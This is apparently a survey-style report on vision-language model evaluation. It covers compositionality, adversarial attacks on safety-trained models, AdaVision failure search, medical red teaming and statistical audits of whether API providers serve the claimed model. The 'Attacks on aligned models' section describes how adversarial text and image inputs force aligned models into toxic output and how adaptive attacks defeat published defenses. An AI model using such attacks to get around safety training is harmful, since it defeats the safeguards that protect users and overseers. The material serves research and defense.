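Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how much of CLIP's trouble comes from the rule. They removed from each image's vector the component that lies along the average of the two caption vectors. Because the caption vectors C₀ and C₁ have equal length, their average is at right angles to their difference:

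(C₀ + C₁) · (C₀ − C₁) = ‖C₀‖² − ‖C₁‖² = 0

The change therefore can't affect which caption scores higher for a given image. It only makes scores comparable between images. One CLIP model rose from 9% to 31% on Winoground, so the scoring rule had hidden much of the model's ability. In the other 69% of items, the correct caption didn't score higher than the other caption for at least one image, and no adjustment of this kind can fix that.

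None of this changes the models' poor results on CREPE, because its main tests give a model one image and several captions, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the two scoring rules are identical in that format.

The most direct follow-up is *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues. Gandhi, the first author, also worked on CREPE. The team tested seven models that match images with text, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. To see whether the difficulty lies in combining parts, they split captions into single facts and checked whether a model got every fact right separately. On captions with objects, attributes and relations, six models did better with the separate facts, but only by about 1 to 5 points. The seventh, which had special training in combining parts, did better with whole captions.

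So joint reasoning explains only part of the decline. Much of the rest came from captions containing several things of the same kind. Each additional attribute, for example, lowered a model's score on attributes by about 2 to 4 points. Two models with special compositional training still got worse on CREPE as captions grew.

CREPE is still in use, and *MLLMCLIP* (2026) includes it among 11 tests of compositionality. The weakness CREPE revealed persists in recent models that match images with text. Gandhi and colleagues' results don't extend to models that generate text, and GPT-4.1's Winoground score suggests that text-generating models can do far better.

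### Attacks on aligned models

Gao and colleagues thanked Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, for helping to assess the risks of OpenFlamingo's first release. Gao, Awadalla and Carlini then worked with Nasr and others on the broader question of whether models with safety training still behave well when someone deliberately searches for the worst possible input (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). Such a search can imitate a real attacker, but the researchers were mainly interested in how badly a system can fail.

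They first tried two existing methods that automatically search for text to make a model produce toxic language. The better one succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and up to 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training, it succeeded at most 8% of the time.

This result could mean either that Vicuna is robust or that the attacks are too weak to find inputs that would break it. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tried the attacks on problems that they knew had solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but certain unusual text before it makes the model produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers found such cases by trying huge numbers of inputs, then checked whether the attacks could also find a solution. The better attack solved 11% of the problems, and 31% when it could change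 ten times as much text.

If an attack usually misses solutions known to exist, its failure doesn't show that a model has none. A developer whose attack fails has therefore learned little about the model unless the attack has passed a test like this one. The test doesn't show that Vicuna was unsafe, though. Its problems were also demanding, since the same attack did much better at getting toxic text from GPT-2. The 11% therefore doesn't indicate how many harmful inputs the attack missed on Vicuna.

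The results for image attacks were clearer. An attacker can search for harmful images much more efficiently than for harmful text, because pixels can be adjusted by tiny amounts, while text can only change by whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They didn't test OpenFlamingo, but it also connects an image encoder to a language model. The altered images made every model produce the chosen toxic text in every trial. LLaVA needed the smallest changes. The researchers call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average changes they report for the other models are only three to five times larger.

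The study didn't show that the attack would work on commercial systems. The researchers had full access to the small open models they attacked, and GPT-4's image input wasn't yet public. The harm was also modest. They counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word, and one text attack made Vicuna swear and then add that it was kidding. When an altered image made a model give criminal advice, the advice was poor. Carlini and colleagues expected more capable models to give more dangerous answers.

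They conjectured that better text attacks would also defeat aligned models. The success of image attacks supports this but doesn't prove it, because an image can put a language model into states that no text produces. A month later, in July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture by publishing an automated text attack that worked on Vicuna and often carried over to commercial chatbots.

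In 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed a defense called circuit breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. They reported that a vision-language model protected this way withstood image attacks. But the argument about failed attacks applies to defenses too. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 published defenses for language models, with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of those defenses had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

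## Failures found by human testers and by audits of commercial services

The attacks on aligned models used inputs that nobody would send by accident, but vision models also fail on ordinary photos. A fixed benchmark such as WILDS can only reveal failures on the images it contains. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that helps people search billions of images for other failures. Part of the work came out of Gao's internship at Microsoft Research, according to a footnote.

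### How AdaVision works

A tester starts by describing a group of images in a few words, such as "stop sign". The search then goes like this:

1. CLIP turns the description into a vector. AdaVision fetches the images with the closest vectors from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images.
2. The model under test processes the images, and the tester marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
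3. AdaVision blends the vector of the description with those of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, and fetches images close to the blend. If the model missed two snow-covered signs, the next batch will probably contain more snow.
4. Small classifiers trained on the tester's labels move likely failures to the top of the batch.
5. When the tester has found enough failures, GPT-3 suggests new groups to try. Its prompts ask, for example, what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see, and include earlier groups with many failures. The tester chooses which suggestions to follow.

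Gao and colleagues try to find bugs, their term for groups of images that a person can describe and on which the model fails far more often than usual. A developer can work out what data to collect from a description like "stop signs in snow", but not from a list of unrelated errors.

### What the testers found

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool. Sixteen tested the image classifier ViT-H/14, sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight tested the captioning model OFA-Huge. Each person did one round with the full tool and one with a plain CLIP search, and each round lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

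The testers found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the plain search. Twelve of the 40 found at least two bugs with the full tool, compared with one person using the plain search. The classifier tended to predict "microwave" when a photo showed a kitchen countertop, and Google's detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

The plain search lacked adaptive retrieval, automatic labels and GPT-3 suggestions, so the study can't show how much each feature helped. In a separate experiment on 12 broad groups, adaptive retrieval alone also found more failures than searching by description.

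Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision with Domino, which automatically clusters a model's errors on a benchmark and writes a caption for each cluster. If a caption describes a real bug, the model should also fail often on new images that match it. The researchers collected 50 new images for each description and measured these failure rates, in percent:

| Source of the descriptions | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
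|---|---|---|
| Generic ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |

The paper describes AdaVision's rates as two to three times Domino's, though the exact ratios range from 2.2 to 3.9. Testers had found the AdaVision groups using only ViT-H/14, so the bugs carried over to a model they had never tested. The table leaves out Domino captions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object. These made up 62% of the captions from one method and 33% from the other.

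The comparison somewhat favors AdaVision, because the researchers used the five groups with the most failures for each object, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects. The rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, since testers were looking for the worst cases.

### Fixing the failures

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the AdaVision groups. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 generic photos of the same objects. Accuracy changed as follows:

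| Test images | Before | Generic photos | AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the same groups | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Google Images results for the same groups | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| ImageNet, the original benchmark | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The same objects in five out-of-distribution datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Fine-tuning fixed most of the failures without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. But fine-tuning only on generic web photos of the same objects produced about half of the gain on the failing groups and two-thirds of the gain on the out-of-distribution datasets.

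A model could also learn a new shortcut, such as never answering "microwave". To check for this, the researchers tested 19 contrasting groups, including kitchens that did contain microwaves, and accuracy on them didn't fall.

AdaVision works best on everyday scenes. LAION-5B may not suit specialized fields such as medical or satellite imaging, and CLIP retrieves worse matches when a description involves several relations, the weakness CREPE measured. Fixing a detector or captioning model would also take more work, because a "failed" label doesn't provide the correct answer.

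### Red teaming in medicine

People can also search for failures in language models. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) asked 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to write realistic medical prompts that might expose flaws. Four versions of ChatGPT gave 1,504 responses to the 376 prompts. Reviewers with medical training judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate, and about half of those contained false information. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a later review, describes red teaming as a useful way to find such errors.

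For 21.5% of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response but at least one later version didn't. Because the participants were trying to cause failures, these figures don't show how often ChatGPT gives doctors bad answers. The models are also now old.

The paper's dozens of authors include an Irena Gao. She is probably the researcher this report covers, since the paper's affiliations include Stanford's computer science department, but this is unconfirmed.

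### Testing whether two models are the same

In both of these studies, a person had to judge whether an output was wrong. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, deals with changes to a model that a customer can't spot by reading a few outputs. A provider that sells access to Llama-3 70B, for example, may have quantized the model (stored its weights with fewer bits), fine-tuned it, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written.

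The customer chooses some prompts and collects several outputs for each, both from the service and from a reference, such as the weights Meta released. The null hypothesis is that the two give every possible output y to every prompt x with the same probability:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

P is the reference and Q is the service. The reference can also be the same service at an earlier date, so a customer can check whether a closed model has changed.

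A two-sample test needs a measure of how far apart the two sets of outputs are. Gao and her coauthors use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two outputs from the reference, q and q′ are two from the service, and E is an average over pairs of outputs to the same prompt. The kernel k measures how similar two outputs are. If the service runs the same model, its outputs should resemble the reference's as much as the reference's resemble each other, so the MMD should be close to zero.

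The kernel in the main test is based on Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. It counts the positions at which they match:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

"Cat" and "bat" match in two places, so their similarity is 2. The test usually compares tokens, but it compares characters when a service returns only plain text.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Name an animal". The reference answers "cat", "cat", "cat" and "bat", and the service answers "cat", "dog", "dog" and "dog". The matching letters add up like this:

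| Pairs | Total matches | Number of pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reference answers | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Two service answers | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| One answer from each | 11 | 16 | 0.6875 |

The estimated MMD is therefore 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.6875 = 2.625.

The customer can use a permutation test to find out whether 2.625 is surprisingly large. If the two models are the same, it doesn't matter which answers came from which model, so the customer splits the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of groupings with an MMD at least as large as the original. Five of the 35 possible groupings reach 2.625, so p = 5/35, or about 0.14. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the customer can't reject the null hypothesis that the models are the same.

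If the service had answered "dog" all four times, the MMD would be 5.5. Only the original grouping would reach that value, so p would be 1/35, or about 0.03, and the customer would conclude that the models differ.

With hundreds of outputs, there are too many groupings to try them all, so the customer tries a random selection. In their main experiments, Gao and her coauthors used another method, which requires more reference outputs. They drew both samples from the reference, usually 1,000 times, and counted how often the MMD was at least as large as the one measured for the service.

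### How often the test detects a change

The researchers tested their method on five Llama and Mistral models, using 25 prompts that asked the models to continue a Wikipedia passage. They compared the original models with quantized and watermarked versions. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test detected the altered versions with a median power of 77.4%. It was designed to flag unchanged models no more than about 5% of the time.

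A simpler kernel that only counts identical outputs did much worse than the Hamming kernel. Two 50-token outputs are almost never identical, even when they come from the same model, so small samples rarely contain any matches. In one comparison, the Hamming test detected 4-bit quantization 93% of the time, compared with 5% for the exact-match test.

However, the MMD with the Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model outputs "hot tea" or "iced coffee" equally often, and another outputs "hot coffee" or "iced tea" equally often. "Hot" and "tea" each appear in half of both models' outputs, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

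Power also varied greatly between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 70B but detected it only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. It was weak at telling 16-bit from full-precision weights. It detected replacement with a different model much more easily, with 100% power except when both models were Llamas.

### The 2024 audit

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine providers. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. They ran each test ten times at a 1% threshold and failed an endpoint if at least half the runs rejected it. Each test cost less than a dollar.

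Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks AI. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

All four of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The team didn't share the work with any of the providers before publication.

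Passing the test doesn't prove that a service runs the original weights. Together AI said publicly at the time that it used quantization. In the researchers' checks under the audit's rules, the test almost never detected 8-bit quantization of the two smaller models. The results are more than two years old, and a provider can change its service at any time.

### Why a difference isn't proof of cheating

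The test can show that outputs differ, but it can't identify the cause. An endpoint would also fail if its temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, were wrong. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured large distances between copies of the same model, even on Together AI, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the model.

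In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the Hamming test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and the test flagged the service every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each output, which moved every later character by one position, so even identical text no longer lined up. When the researchers restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%.

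A model that differs from the original isn't necessarily worse. Gao and her coauthors tested versions of Llama-3.1 8B on 20 programming problems. The audit accepted Meta's full-precision weights, which solved 67%, and the 16-bit weights, which solved 39%. Fireworks AI's version failed the audit but solved 68%, while Perplexity's failed and solved only 6%. Amazon's version solved 52%, which is between the scores of the two accepted versions. The researchers recommend treating a large MMD as a reason to inspect the outputs by hand.

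### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues examined how well the audit's test would work if providers were trying to hide substitutions, a case the audit wasn't designed around. Such a provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. When 20% of outputs came from an 8-bit version of a 70B Llama model, the Hamming test detected it about as often as it would raise a false alarm. On smaller models, the test detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time, even when every output came from it.

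That second result only partly matches the original paper, which also reported low power for Llama-3.1 8B but 79% power for Llama-3 8B. Cai and colleagues therefore dispute how useful the test is against small or partial changes, but not its mathematics.

They suggest secure hardware that can certify which model it is running. This would give much stronger evidence than comparing text, but unlike the Hamming test, it would need the provider to cooperate by installing the hardware.

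Zhu and colleagues tried to improve on the Hamming test, which sends each prompt several times. A provider could notice the repetition and answer those requests with the genuine model. Their rank-based uniformity test sends each prompt to the service only once, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. The customer then generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the model.

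The test scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the 100 local ones. If both are the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so about a tenth of its answers should rank in the top tenth. A clear departure from this even spread means the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues compared the tests using 100 requests to the service and many different mixtures of genuine and substitute outputs. They averaged power over the mixtures, so a score of 1 would mean perfect detection:

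| Change to the model | Rank-based test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (Gemma or Mistral) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. The comparison may understate the Hamming test's power, because it used only 10 prompts, and Gao and her coauthors had found that power increases with more prompts.

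The rank-based test works only for open-weight models, because it needs a local copy that reveals the probability of each token. The Hamming test needs only text, so it can compare a closed model with its own earlier outputs. Zhu and colleagues did not try their rank-based test against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

### Settings, filters and routing

Customers may not care about every difference a test detects. Gao and her coauthors' test flagged a large change in temperature at least 97% of the time, though the model was the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit meant to catch replaced models and ignore changes to a model's settings. It flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small temperature change 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was set to reason for more or less time, so it doesn't fully distinguish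 replaced models from changed settings.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, which pass customers' requests to models run by other companies. Its method, tested on 16 models, tests whether a relay substituted another model and estimates what share of requests went to the substitute.

Another argument from 2026 is that checking a model's weights isn't enough for safety. Two services can run identical weights and still respond differently to a dangerous request, because one has a stricter hidden prompt or filter, or because a router sends the request to a different system. Hardware that certified only the weights wouldn't detect these differences.

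The Hamming test compares the outputs of the whole service, so it can detect such differences, but only on the prompts the customer chooses. A filter that blocks only requests about weapons would not change how the service continues a Wikipedia passage. A customer who wants to know whether two services are equally safe has to include harmful requests in the test.
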